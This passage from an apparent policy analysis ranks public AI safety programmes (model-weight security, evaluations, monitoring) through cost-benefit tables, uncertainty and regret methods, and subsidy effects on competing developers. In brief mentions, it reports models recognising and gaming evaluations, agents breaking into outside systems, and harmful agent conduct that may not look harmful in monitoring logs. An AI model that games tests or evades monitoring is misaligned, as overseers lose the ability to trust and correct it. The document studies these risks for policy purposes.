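| Security | $80m | $125m |
| Evaluations | $100m | $95m |
| Monitoring | $50m | $75m |

Security moves back into first place because low additionality now reduces its costs as well as its benefits. The tax cost doesn't explain the change, since it is the same $25 million for each programme.

The 25 cents is an assumption. Bastani, in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, finds no scholarly consensus on how to define this cost or how large it is. According to Johansson and Kriström (2025), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, raising another euro in tax often costs society more than a euro, but sometimes less. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the extra cost of American federal taxes at 14 to 52 cents per dollar. All three programmes still have a positive net benefit and stay in the same order anywhere in that range.

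In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) brought back the 1992 rules for weighing the costs and benefits of US federal programmes. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* includes a section on "excess burdens", economists' term for the extra cost of taxation. An American department ranking AI programmes should therefore check what the circular requires before choosing its own figure for that cost.

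### Which ranking to use

A safety agency with a fixed budget, told to reduce AI risk as far as possible, should rank the measures by added benefit, which puts evaluations first. A finance ministry deciding whether to raise taxes for any of these programmes should rank them by net benefit to society, which puts security first.

The disagreement is over how much to value a dollar left with a developer. The net-benefit formula values it at a full dollar. If the government values it at less than 40 cents, evaluations rank first. A British government paying an American developer might reasonably value it at close to zero, because most of the shareholders probably live abroad. At zero, evaluations are worth $75 million, security $55 million and monitoring $25 million.

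Net benefit is a poor guide when programmes differ in size, since a large programme can have a higher net benefit and still return less per dollar. *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference* (Finkelstein and Hendren, 2020) uses a ratio called the *marginal value of public funds*, which is what the beneficiaries would pay for a policy divided by its net cost to the government. The beneficiaries of the security programme include developers, who gain $70 million, and the public, which gains $180 million. The programme's net cost is $100 million, so its ratio is 2.5. The ratio is 2.2 for evaluations and 2.0 for monitoring.

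### Dividing the budget

Even if security comes first, it shouldn't get all the money, because its returns diminish. Suppose each further $100 million in a programme brings half the benefit of the one before, with additionality unchanged. A funder should then buy in this order:

| Next $100m goes to | Benefit if all the work is additional | Net benefit to society | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
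| Security, first $100m | $600m | $125m | $125m |
| Evaluations, first $100m | $250m | $95m | $220m |
| Monitoring, first $100m | $300m | $75m | $295m |
| Security, second $100m | $300m | $35m | $330m |
| Monitoring, second $100m | $150m | $0 | $330m |

Spending $300 million on one increment of each programme brings a net benefit of $295 million. Spending it all on security brings only $150 million, because the third increment loses $10 million. The funder should stop at $400 million, even if money is left in the budget.

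Returns don't always diminish so smoothly. Half of a security project may be worth almost nothing if attackers still have one way to reach the model weights, so the funder should rank the whole project as a single item.

### Programmes that depend on one another

The evaluation programme's estimated benefit of $250 million is based on a 50% chance that someone acts on a fault after a test finds it. Suppose half of those actions are building a monitor for the fault, and developers would build those monitors only with help from the monitoring programme. Without that programme, the chance of action halves to 25% and the benefit of evaluations falls to $125 million. Their net benefit is then 0.8 × ($125 million − $100 million) − $25 million, a loss of $5 million.

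A funder with $200 million who simply takes the top two programmes from the list now makes an expensive mistake.

| Programmes funded | Sum of the separate net benefits | Net benefit after the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Security and evaluations | $220m | $120m |
| Security and monitoring | $200m | $200m |
| Evaluations and monitoring | $170m | $170m |
| All three | $295m | $295m |

Monitoring is last on the list, but cutting it from the full set costs $175 million, more than cutting either of the others. So when programmes depend on one another, the funder should compare combinations. There are only seven to check with three programmes, but 1,023 with ten, where it makes more sense to look for the few strong dependencies and test those.

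Programmes can also overlap. If the three risk reductions act independently on the same loss, together they remove about 5.65% of it, compared with 5.75% if a funder adds them up. The difference is about $20 million a year, which is small enough to ignore. Overlap becomes serious when two programmes tend to catch the same cases.

The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2027* estimates the revenue lost to each tax break separately and gives no total, because changing several at once could change the effect of each. For the same reason, a table of AI programmes should leave out the total unless someone has checked how the programmes interact.

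### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned explicit models to compare ways of bringing people into AI safety research. Results appear in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

The models measure benefit in *quality-adjusted research years*. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which makes AI models harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. The modellers adjust for less experienced people, less relevant topics, later work and the chance that someone leaves the field. A programme's benefit is the difference in expected research years with and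 without it, so the estimate already allows for additionality.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
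| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Online safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, partly about AI safety | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event looks almost 9 times as good as the workshop per dollar, but nobody could expect $9 million spent on social events to produce 260,000 research years. The modellers warn that the ranking could change at other budget sizes. They also count only technical research, which is unfair to the Atlas Fellowship because it had other aims.

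Whether programmes for students or for professionals rank higher depends heavily on the discount rate. In the models, research that begins next year is worth 20% less than research that begins today, because early researchers can do more to shape a growing field. At that rate, one research year now is worth six that start in eight years, about when some of today's undergraduates would finish a PhD. People who think later research will be more valuable, since it can use more advanced AI models, would reverse the discount. At very low discount rates, undergraduate stipends become the best programme. The discount rate doesn't change the order of the professional programmes, because they all affect research at about the same time.

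Publishing the code let outsiders check the assumptions. One reader of the student analysis looked for a tenfold ability weight, found an average of one in the code, and asked where the ten came from. It would also be useful to be able to check the assumptions behind a public budget this way.

For a government, the main limitation of these models is that they measure research years, which are an input, and don't estimate how much a research year lowers the expected loss. A government can use them to compare a workshop with a stipend, but not with a better-protected server. They also assign no value to the work of politicians and officials.

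### Asking experts for a ranking

In two more recent projects, experts scored safety work directly. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts rated research areas from a list of 105. They scored each area out of five for importance (how much solving it would reduce severe harm from AI) and for tractability (how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring). Each area's rank came from multiplying its two average scores.

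Evaluations ranked second and third. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers scored 20.2 out of 25, followed by tests for deception and related behaviour. Monitoring of AI agents was fourth with 19.7. Among security measures, access control scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and weight security scored 4.5 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these security areas probably need larger programmes over several years, and recommend that funders with more than $10 million start them. A funder with $100 million therefore can't just give ten times as much to each priority in the $10 million ranking.

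The scores come from very few people. Only three experts rated the biological and nuclear tests, and if one of them had scored those tests one point lower on importance, they would have fallen from second place to fifth. Many of the people invited had written papers in the areas on the list and may have favoured their own field. The survey also had no question about what companies would do without public funding, so its scores need an adjustment for additionality before they can guide a public budget.

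Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to include that adjustment. Fourteen workshop participants rated how important 68 security projects were, and seven other experts rated the effort each would take. Researchers then counted the existing efforts on each project and calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

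If four groups already work on a project, the formula credits a fifth group with one fifth of the project's importance. This is a crude measure of additionality, because it counts a small team and a giant company equally and ignores the possibility that a newcomer does something the others can't.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Public hub of AI security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |
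| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Production-ready confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The two orders are nearly the reverse of each other. Only the auditing protocols are in the top ten on both scores. The paper also counts the framework for agents, but its own figures put that eleventh on importance. Confidential computing is about five times as important as the hub, but its combined figure for effort and existing work is more than 400 times as large. Importance is unlikely to affect the order when the other part of the formula varies that much. "Effort" here also includes organisational difficulty, so the result doesn't measure return per dollar.

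The importance scale also makes the ranking sensitive to single ratings. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the step from 4 to 5 is worth 90 points. If one of 14 raters had given the framework for agents a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by 6.4 points, enough to lift it from eleventh to sixth.

Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. They disclosed that the recommendations could expand its market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for any influence on the results. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) sums up the division fairly: the most cost-effective projects are foundational work such as shared resources, while the most important tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A small foundation might well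 begin with the hub, but a government that did so would neglect the projects that only it can carry out.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a larger study but less useful for choosing programmes. It surveyed 272 experts about how severe different risks are and who should deal with them, but not about the cost or effectiveness of remedies. It can help a funder choose the hazard in the first step, and it proposes a further study on remedies.

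Fist, Khan and colleagues do not rank policies numerically in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They keep only policies that pass five criteria, one of which is that a policy must cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger from automated AI research proves unlikely. The criteria work well for removing bad proposals from a long list, but they don't show which to fund first, and 23 recommendations across seven areas are more than most departments could start at once.

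### Errors to look for in a finished table

An official who receives a ranking from someone else can often find mistakes without redoing the analysis.

| Error | How it shows in the table |
|---|---|
| Using average returns for new money | Doubling a programme's budget exactly doubles its benefit |
| Ignoring what companies would buy anyway | Basic account protection and outage prevention are near the top |
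| Counting one benefit twice | The same repaired fault earns credit under both testing and monitoring |
| Comparing different periods | One programme has ten years of benefits and one year of costs |
| Treating displaced money inconsistently | No single formula reproduces every row |
| Leaving out costs beyond the budget | The cost column has no entry for slower research, lost privacy or accidents during tests |
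| Ranking only by ratio | A tiny programme comes first, with no estimate for a larger budget |
| Ignoring dependencies | Removing the bottom programme leaves every other benefit unchanged |
| Claiming too much precision | A programme ranks above another because of a difference of $1 million |

A programme missing from the list is easy to overlook. The three-programme example includes nothing for repairing hospital software or stockpiling vaccines, and either might rank above all three. Before approving a ranking, an official should ask who drew up the list of proposals and what they left off it.

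## When the benefits are too uncertain to rank

The worked example gave every quantity a single value. A real funder would have a range for each, and the ranges for two programmes will often overlap. The funder can be very unsure how large a hazard is without this changing the order of the programmes, but even slight uncertainty about what a measure achieves can reverse it. The funder may also be unsure whether the measure works in the way its supporters think.

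### The size of the hazard

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which experts and forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed about 100-fold on the most extreme risks from AI. In the three-programme example, a range that wide could put the expected loss anywhere from $2 billion to $200 billion a year.

The size of the hazard would not change how the three programmes rank by benefit per public dollar. Each programme costs $100 million. Public money spent on evaluations removes 1% of the expected loss (a 1.25% reduction times 0.8 for additionality), compared with 0.9% for security and 0.75% for monitoring. If the hazard were ten times as large, all three would provide ten times the benefit.

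Net benefit to society is different, because the costs stay fixed while the hazard grows. The formula from the worked example gives, in millions of dollars,

security = 0.9% × expected loss − 55

evaluations = 1% × expected loss − 105

monitoring = 0.75% × expected loss − 75

| Expected loss per year | Security | Evaluations | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | −$37m | −$85m | −$60m |
| $10bn | $35m | −$5m | $0 |
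| $20bn | $125m | $95m | $75m |
| $50bn | $395m | $395m | $300m |
| $200bn | $1,745m | $1,895m | $1,425m |

Evaluations cost society $50 million more than security, because more of the public money pays for extra work, but they remove an extra 0.1% of the expected loss. If the expected loss exceeds $50 billion, that 0.1% is worth more than $50 million, and evaluations are the better choice. A finance ministry choosing between the two only has to decide whether the expected loss is above or below $50 billion.

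Monitoring does worse than security in every row, so decision theorists would say that security *dominates* it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option. So if the ministry could fund only one programme and were uncertain only about the size of the hazard, it could rule out monitoring straight away.

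Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, virtually anything that improves the odds even slightly will be worth its cost. The bottom row of the table is consistent with this claim, since all three programmes pass easily. But a low break-even figure doesn't show which programme to fund.

All this assumes that every part of the hazard grows by the same proportion. In the example, stolen and altered models account for $4 billion of the $20 billion. If the funder has underestimated that part alone by 12%, security adds slightly more than $200 million and ranks above evaluations even per public dollar.

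The ranking of measures against different hazards can change in the same way. Removing 1% of a $15 billion cyber hazard is worth $150 million, and removing 2% of a $5 billion biological hazard is worth $100 million. The biological measure ranks higher if its hazard turns out to be more than $7.5 billion.

### The effect of a measure

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. In his model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to limit how long development takes. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times too dangerous without protection, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This takes 17 months if a developer devotes all its computing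 power to safety, and the regulator allows 30 months for development. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Gan takes his inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the scenario illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate the risk.

Small errors in the estimated effects can change the ranking of the three programmes. The example assumed that hardening prevents 30% of thefts. If it prevented 35%, security would add $210 million instead of $180 million and rank above evaluations, which add $200 million. I doubt that any existing evidence is precise enough to distinguish 30% from 35%.

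### Whether the causal account is right

The estimated benefit of evaluations depends on a model behaving in tests much as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise evaluations and exploit loopholes in them. If behaviour in tests reveals little about behaviour in use, the true risk reduction could be close to zero, or negative, instead of slightly below 1.25%. Similarly, the estimated benefit of hardening depends on attackers needing to steal or alter a model, and that of monitoring depends on harmful conduct looking harmful in the logs.

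RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which people don't know, or don't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. More data of the same kind may not reduce this uncertainty. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Another thousand runs of a test would show more precisely how often a model misbehaves in that test, but a funder would need different evidence, such as logs of real use, to learn what the model does when it detects no sign of a test.

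A funder can allow for this by attaching a probability to the causal account. If evaluations add $200 million in benefits when the account is right and nothing when it is wrong, their expected benefit falls below security's $180 million once the funder is less than 90% confident in the account. But the funder also has to discount security's benefits for doubts about its own causal account. Otherwise evaluations would rank below security mainly because evaluators have been more open about their weaknesses.

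Climate scientists have a similar problem. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has shown that one of them is best. Manski argues that policymakers should use several credible models and treat each as possibly correct, instead of merging them into one forecast. An AI funder could likewise rank the programmes under each plausible account of their benefits and check whether the order changes.

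### What it is worth to find out first

Suppose two programmes cost the same and a funder can afford only one. The first would certainly bring a benefit of $150 million, while the second has an even chance of bringing $400 million or nothing. The second has the higher average benefit, $200 million, so a funder who cares only about the average should choose it.

Now suppose the funder can learn beforehand whether the gamble will succeed. Half the time the answer is yes, and the funder takes the $400 million. The other half, the funder switches to the sure programme and gets $150 million. The average rises to

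50% × $400m + 50% × $150m = $275m

The *value of information* is the improvement it allows over the best choice without it. Here that improvement is $75 million, so even the best pilot study of the gamble is worth no more than that.

Real pilots make mistakes, so they are worth less than a perfect one. A pilot that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the gamble is good or bad, is worth $35 million. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the gamble still averages $160 million after a discouraging result and the funder would choose it anyway. Before paying for a study, a funder should write down which result would change the decision.

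This test often counts against research into the size of the hazard. Suppose the finance ministry can fund either security or evaluations, and thinks an expected loss of $20 billion and one of $100 billion are equally likely. Learning which figure is right would improve its choice by only $15 million on average, even though one is five times the other. An agency that ranks measures by benefit per public dollar would gain nothing, because its ranking wouldn't change.

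Better evidence about effects can be worth far more. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who must prepare for the least productive safety research its policy can tolerate gives up 13% of the value customers would get from AI services over five years. If the regulator knew the research was as productive as the scenario assumes, it could give up as little as 4.1% with a policy of the same general type.

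### When waiting costs more than it teaches

The pilot also takes time. Suppose it lasts a year and the two programmes bring those benefits every year. A funder who runs neither programme during the pilot loses an average of $200 million, then gains $75 million in each later year from choosing better. Recovering the loss takes three years after the pilot, ignoring discounting and the price of the pilot. If the funder runs the sure programme during the pilot, the average loss is only $50 million, which is more than recovered in the first year afterwards.

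AI may change substantially within three years. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months, so they would double more than twice during a year-long pilot. If the pilot's findings remained valid for only two more years, it would return $150 million, less than the $200 million lost by doing nothing.

Research on slowing AI development comes to a similar conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates how one more month of delay changes the total hazard. The month helps if safety research produces protection for later models; otherwise it only adds a month of exposure to existing models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds that whether the protection outweighs the exposure depends on the hazard and on how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences.

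There is also a case for waiting. Gan allows that later safety research may be more productive, though earlier models would then go unprotected. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A funder can ease the dilemma by starting with commitments that are easy to reverse, such as hiring incident investigators on two-year contracts rather than constructing a purpose-built data centre.

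### Robust choice and portfolios

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) criticises plans that start from a single forecast. Either people can't agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or they agree and the plan fails when the forecast turns out wrong. In *robust decision making*, analysts instead test each plan in hundreds of possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them.

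The table below does this on a small scale with the three programmes. The last column shows an equal split of the $100 million, assuming that a third of the money brings a third of the benefit.

| Scenario | Security | Evaluations | Monitoring | A third to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $125m | $95m | $75m | $98m |
| Models recognise 41.1% of tests | $125m | $13m | $75m | $71m |
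| Stolen models stay dangerous for two years | $5m | $95m | $75m | $58m |
| Monitoring flags half as many harmful sessions | $125m | $95m | $0 | $73m |
| Hazard is $5bn instead of $20bn | −$10m | −$55m | −$38m | −$34m |

If the ministry wants at least $50 million in each of the first four scenarios, only the equal split qualifies. In the original example, that protection means giving up $27 million compared with spending everything on security. The $50 million standard is a choice, and evaluations would also qualify if it were $10 million.

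A portfolio like this protects against failures that affect one programme at a time. It doesn't help in the bottom row, where all three programmes lose money because the hazard is smaller. Splitting the budget can also ruin a security project that works only if it is completed.

Some spending is useful under many accounts of how AI could cause harm. Mengesha argues that even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure, so more money should go to preparing a response. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file their plans for specified emergencies in advance. Officials could then find conflicts between plans before anyone had to use them. Jackson makes a related case by imagining four futures between abundance and catastrophe, and argues that resilience is useful in all four and becomes more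 important as accidents get worse. His futures leave out the extremes, though, including disasters that nobody survives, in which preparing for recovery would help little.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer is learning about a new technology. The policy with the best guaranteed result charges a fixed fee and sets a hard limit on development, which changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change. Without the limit, a developer may keep going because no disaster has happened yet, even though that can be weak evidence of safety. The same caution seems sensible for public budgets, where a funder could cap spending on a new monitoring method and raise the cap only after its own checks show that the method works.

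### Minimax regret

Some rules for choosing don't use probabilities. One is *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. In the earlier example, that is the sure $150 million, since the gamble might bring nothing. The choice would be the same if the gamble could bring $4 billion, so following maximin can mean giving up a chance at a very large gain to avoid a modest loss.

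*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best choice the funder could have made in hindsight. A funder who takes the sure programme will regret missing $250 million if the gamble would have succeeded, and one who takes the gamble will regret losing $150 million if it fails. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is the gamble.

If the funder can split the money and benefits are proportional to funding, the rule puts 62.5% into the gamble and the rest into the sure programme. The regret is then about $94 million whichever way the gamble turns out. Manski defends this kind of diversification as a balance between two possible errors. If the gamble has even odds of success, the split produces about $19 million less benefit on average than putting everything into the gamble.

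*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) also uses regret to value information, by measuring how much the information reduces the maximum regret. A perfect pilot would be worth $94 million by this measure and $75 million by the average.

Minimax regret has an odd weakness, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces to the statistician Leonard Savage's original 1951 paper. Suppose the funder must choose just one programme and now has a third option, which brings $300 million if the gamble fails and nothing if it succeeds.

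| Programme | Regret if the gamble succeeds | Regret if the gamble fails | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | $250m | $150m | $250m |
| Gamble | $0 | $300m | $300m |
| Third programme | $400m | $0 | $400m |

The rule now ranks the sure programme above the gamble. The third programme comes last, but adding it has reversed the order of the other two. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing a programme that nobody intends to fund.

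Another weakness of least worst regret analysis is that, under common conditions, two extreme scenarios determine the result and the others hardly matter. Zachary (2016) found this in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, which studies how Great Britain decides how much electricity capacity to buy. Officials who use the rule should therefore spend most of their time checking whether those two scenarios are reasonable.

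All these methods also depend on the list of scenarios. Manski notes that decision theory leaves out "unknown unknowns", possibilities nobody has listed. A list written in 2025 might easily have missed hundreds of test agents joining an attack on Hugging Face.

### Five low-regret criteria

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, give the full list of criteria behind their 23 recommendations. A policy should:

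1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared danger proves unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

The criteria were written for policy on AI systems that do AI research, but they also work as a rough filter for the three measures.

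| Criterion | Evaluations | Security hardening | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible harm | Tests for dangerous skills pass; ordinary reliability tests don't | Passes, since nobody can recall stolen weights | Passes for dangerous agents and weapons, but not for petty fraud |
| Little slowdown in use | Passes if results arrive before the planned release | SL2 and SL3 pass; SL5 may not | Depends on how many harmless sessions it interrupts |
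| Useful if the danger is unlikely | Partly, since shared test software has other uses | Passes, since it also protects trade secrets | Passes, since it also catches ordinary agent errors |
| Fair to cautious developers | Passes if every developer takes the same tests | Doubtful if only careful developers bear the cost | Doubtful if those who look hardest report the most incidents |
| Hard to misuse | Shared tests pass; a secret power to block releases might not | Passes if the standards don't favour one supplier | Tracking people across companies is the weakest case |

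Mid-level security and shared tests for dangerous skills are fairly good choices when the benefits are too uncertain to rank. Monitoring is a better choice when it covers a developer's own agents than when it links the accounts of identifiable people. The Institute for Progress recommends all three kinds of work: at least $84 million a year for the American testing center, model-weight security guidelines that the government tries out in its own facility, and laws on incident reporting.

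The third criterion conflicts with additionality. If a measure is worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely, companies would often buy it themselves, as with basic account protection. A funder who applies the criterion alone could end up funding safe choices that add very little beyond what companies would do anyway.

"Low regret" here also mostly means little regret about having acted. In the three-programme example, funding evaluations loses $55 million if the expected loss is $5 billion, while not funding them gives up $895 million if the expected loss is $100 billion. A filter that guards against the first mistake more than the second will favour doing too little.

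### The bias towards what can be counted

Evaluators can count the faults they find, and monitoring teams can count the accounts they close. Successful security may produce no comparable figure, because thefts that are deterred may never be recorded. If officials treat a missing figure as zero benefit, they will gradually shift money towards the measures that produce the most figures, whether or not those measures prevent the most harm.

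Manski sees the same habit in economics, where researchers often replace the quantity that matters with one they can estimate precisely. He compares them to the drunk who looks for his key under a lamppost because the light is better there. He also quotes the statistician John Tukey, who preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one.

One remedy for missing data is to report a range. Suppose developers tell an evaluator what they did about 80% of the faults it found, and they acted on 60% of those. The share of all faults they acted on is then between 48%, if they ignored the other 20%, and 68%, if they acted on all of them. Manski calls such a range a bound, and calculating it requires no guess about why the data are missing.

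With this range in place of the 50% in the worked example, evaluations add between $192 million and $272 million. Even the lowest figure is above security's $180 million, so a funder ranking by added benefit can put evaluations first without a narrower estimate. The net benefit of evaluations ranges from $87 million to $167 million. Security's $125 million falls near the middle of that range, so either measure could rank first, and the finance ministry would gain from asking developers about the remaining faults.

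Critics of such calculations rightly worry that rough numbers will look more solid than they are, a problem Manski calls "incredible certitude". But an official who ranks programmes by instinct still has to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one, and nobody else can see how they did so. Manski argues that words alone can't settle such trade-offs rigorously. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) similarly criticises planners who choose regret-based methods to avoid assigning probabilities to their scenarios, and suggests they should justify their decisions more scientifically.

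A rough number gives a critic something specific to dispute. Someone who thinks hardening prevents 10% of thefts, not 30%, can put that figure into the formula and see security's added benefit fall from $180 million to $60 million. The critic and the official then know that they disagree about how many thefts hardening prevents, and they can look for evidence.

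## How a subsidy to one developer affects its competitors

The worked example included only the reduction in risk from the developers that take part in each programme. But public money for one company can also make its competitors more careful, faster or more reckless. With these effects included, a $100 million grant might do several times as much good as it does through the recipient's own models, or no good at all.

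### Knowledge, capability and rivalry

The best spillover is safety knowledge that competitors adopt. Suppose a grant pays one developer to find a better way to detect when an agent strays from its task, and the method removes 5% of the risk from that developer's models. If the developer accounts for a fifth of the $20 billion hazard, the benefit is $200 million a year. If four equally risky competitors adopt the method and each gets half the effect, the benefit rises to $600 million a year. Companies are reluctant to pay for research that competitors can copy, even though copying gives the public more benefit from the same grant.

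The same work can make AI more capable. An agent that follows its instructions for ten hours is safer than one that forgets them after two, but it can also do ten-hour jobs, including research on the next model. If the method spreads, every developer can move faster, and governments have less time to prepare. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this "safety-capability entanglement". They add that some safety measures may need advanced AI to work, so a funder can't always avoid the problem by picking projects that don't increase capability.

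A subsidy that strengthens one company also changes how hard the others compete. They might skip tests to catch up, or decide they have lost and slow down. Of the three spillovers, this rivalry effect is the hardest to predict, because it could improve or worsen safety depending on the circumstances.

### When a safer product gets more use

A developer can cancel out a safety gain by selling more. Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk per use of a model by 20%, and hospitals and banks that had refused the model now buy it, increasing its use by 25%. Total risk is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 times its original level, the same as before. A 3% cut in risk per use would be offset by growth in use of about 3.1%.

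The source of the new use matters. In the table below, two developers each start with 100 units of risk, and one installs the safeguard.

| What happens to use | Safer developer's risk | Competitor's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| 25% more, all from new customers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 25% more, all taken from the competitor | 100 | 75 | 175 |

If the developer grows by taking customers from a less safe competitor, total risk falls further. A funder should also not count growth that would have happened without the safeguard. The new customers presumably benefit from using the model, and a finance ministry should count that benefit, but a safety agency that has to reduce risk can't.

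Developers can also offset a safety gain by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing labs in an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across a range of such improvements, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. These percentages are rough because the scenario's inputs are judgements, but a funder who assumes that developers won't respond is probably too optimistic.

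### The safety tax model

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study what happens when a government or a cloud provider changes the price of computing power for developers in a race. The "safety tax" in their subtitle is the extra cost of a safe AI system compared with an equally capable unsafe one.

Each player decides how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. All players decide at the same time. What they get for it is

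performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the player is, while α and β set how quickly results grow with computing power. The most important number is θ, the strength of the trade-off. A more capable system is harder to make safe if θ is positive, but better performance helps safety if θ is negative, as it might be if customers bought only self-driving cars that were both capable and safe.

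A player's safety is its odds of not causing a disaster, so a player with a safety of 9 has a 90% chance of not causing one. Each player's chance of winning the race is its share of the players' total performance. The winner gets a prize of fixed size unless a disaster happens, in which case nobody gets the prize and every player suffers a loss.

When identical players pay the same price for computing, raising that price increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a player with safety odds of 9 quadruples its computing for both purposes. If θ is 2, the odds are multiplied by 4^(0.5 − 2 × 0.5), or one-half, and the chance of causing no disaster falls from 90% to 82%. If θ is 0.5, the same purchase raises that chance to 93%. Cheaper computing for everyone can therefore increase or reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues point out that there is far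 less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to one player tends to reduce safety, and a moderate one can too, because the players compete harder on performance. A very large subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Competitors then have almost no chance of winning, so the subsidised player can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing on safety.

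### Which developer to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues then make one player twice as productive as the other at raising performance, and let the funder halve the price of computing for either one. The better player to subsidize depends on θ and on which players can cause a disaster.

| Trade-off between safety and performance | Any player can cause a disaster | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
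|---|---|---|
| Weak | Subsidise the less productive player | Subsidise the more productive player, unless θ is below −1 |
| Strong | Subsidise the more productive player | Subsidise the more productive player |

When the trade-off is strong, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. Subsidising the leader relieves some of the competitive pressure on it, so it can afford to spend more on safety. When the trade-off is weak, both are willing to spend on safety, and subsidising the leader widens the gap between them, which mainly pushes the weaker developer to spend less on it. The table compares the two subsidies only with each other, not with subsidising nobody, which is the safest policy if the trade-off is strong enough.

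A subsidy to the leading developer can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on whether only the winner's system is dangerous or both developers' systems are. In a made-up example, the leader has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its competitor has a 20% chance, and each is equally likely to win. A subsidy raises the leader's chance of winning to 80% and lowers its chance of causing a disaster to 3%. The competitor, now further behind, cuts corners, which raises its chance of causing a disaster to 30%. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the overall chance of disaster falls from 12.5% to 8.4%. If both systems are dangerous, it rises from 24% to 32%.

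The winner-only case fits a future in which the first company to build some very powerful system decides everything that follows. The incidents of 2026 look more like the case where any player can cause a disaster, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems although neither company had won. A funder worried about theft, misuse or runaway agents should therefore give that case more weight.

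In the model, subsidising the more careful developer reliably improves safety only if one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, and only if the danger comes from the winner. With a smaller difference in beliefs, the subsidy can reduce safety. If the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, because the careful one won't cut its safety as much under pressure.

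### Assumptions and later models

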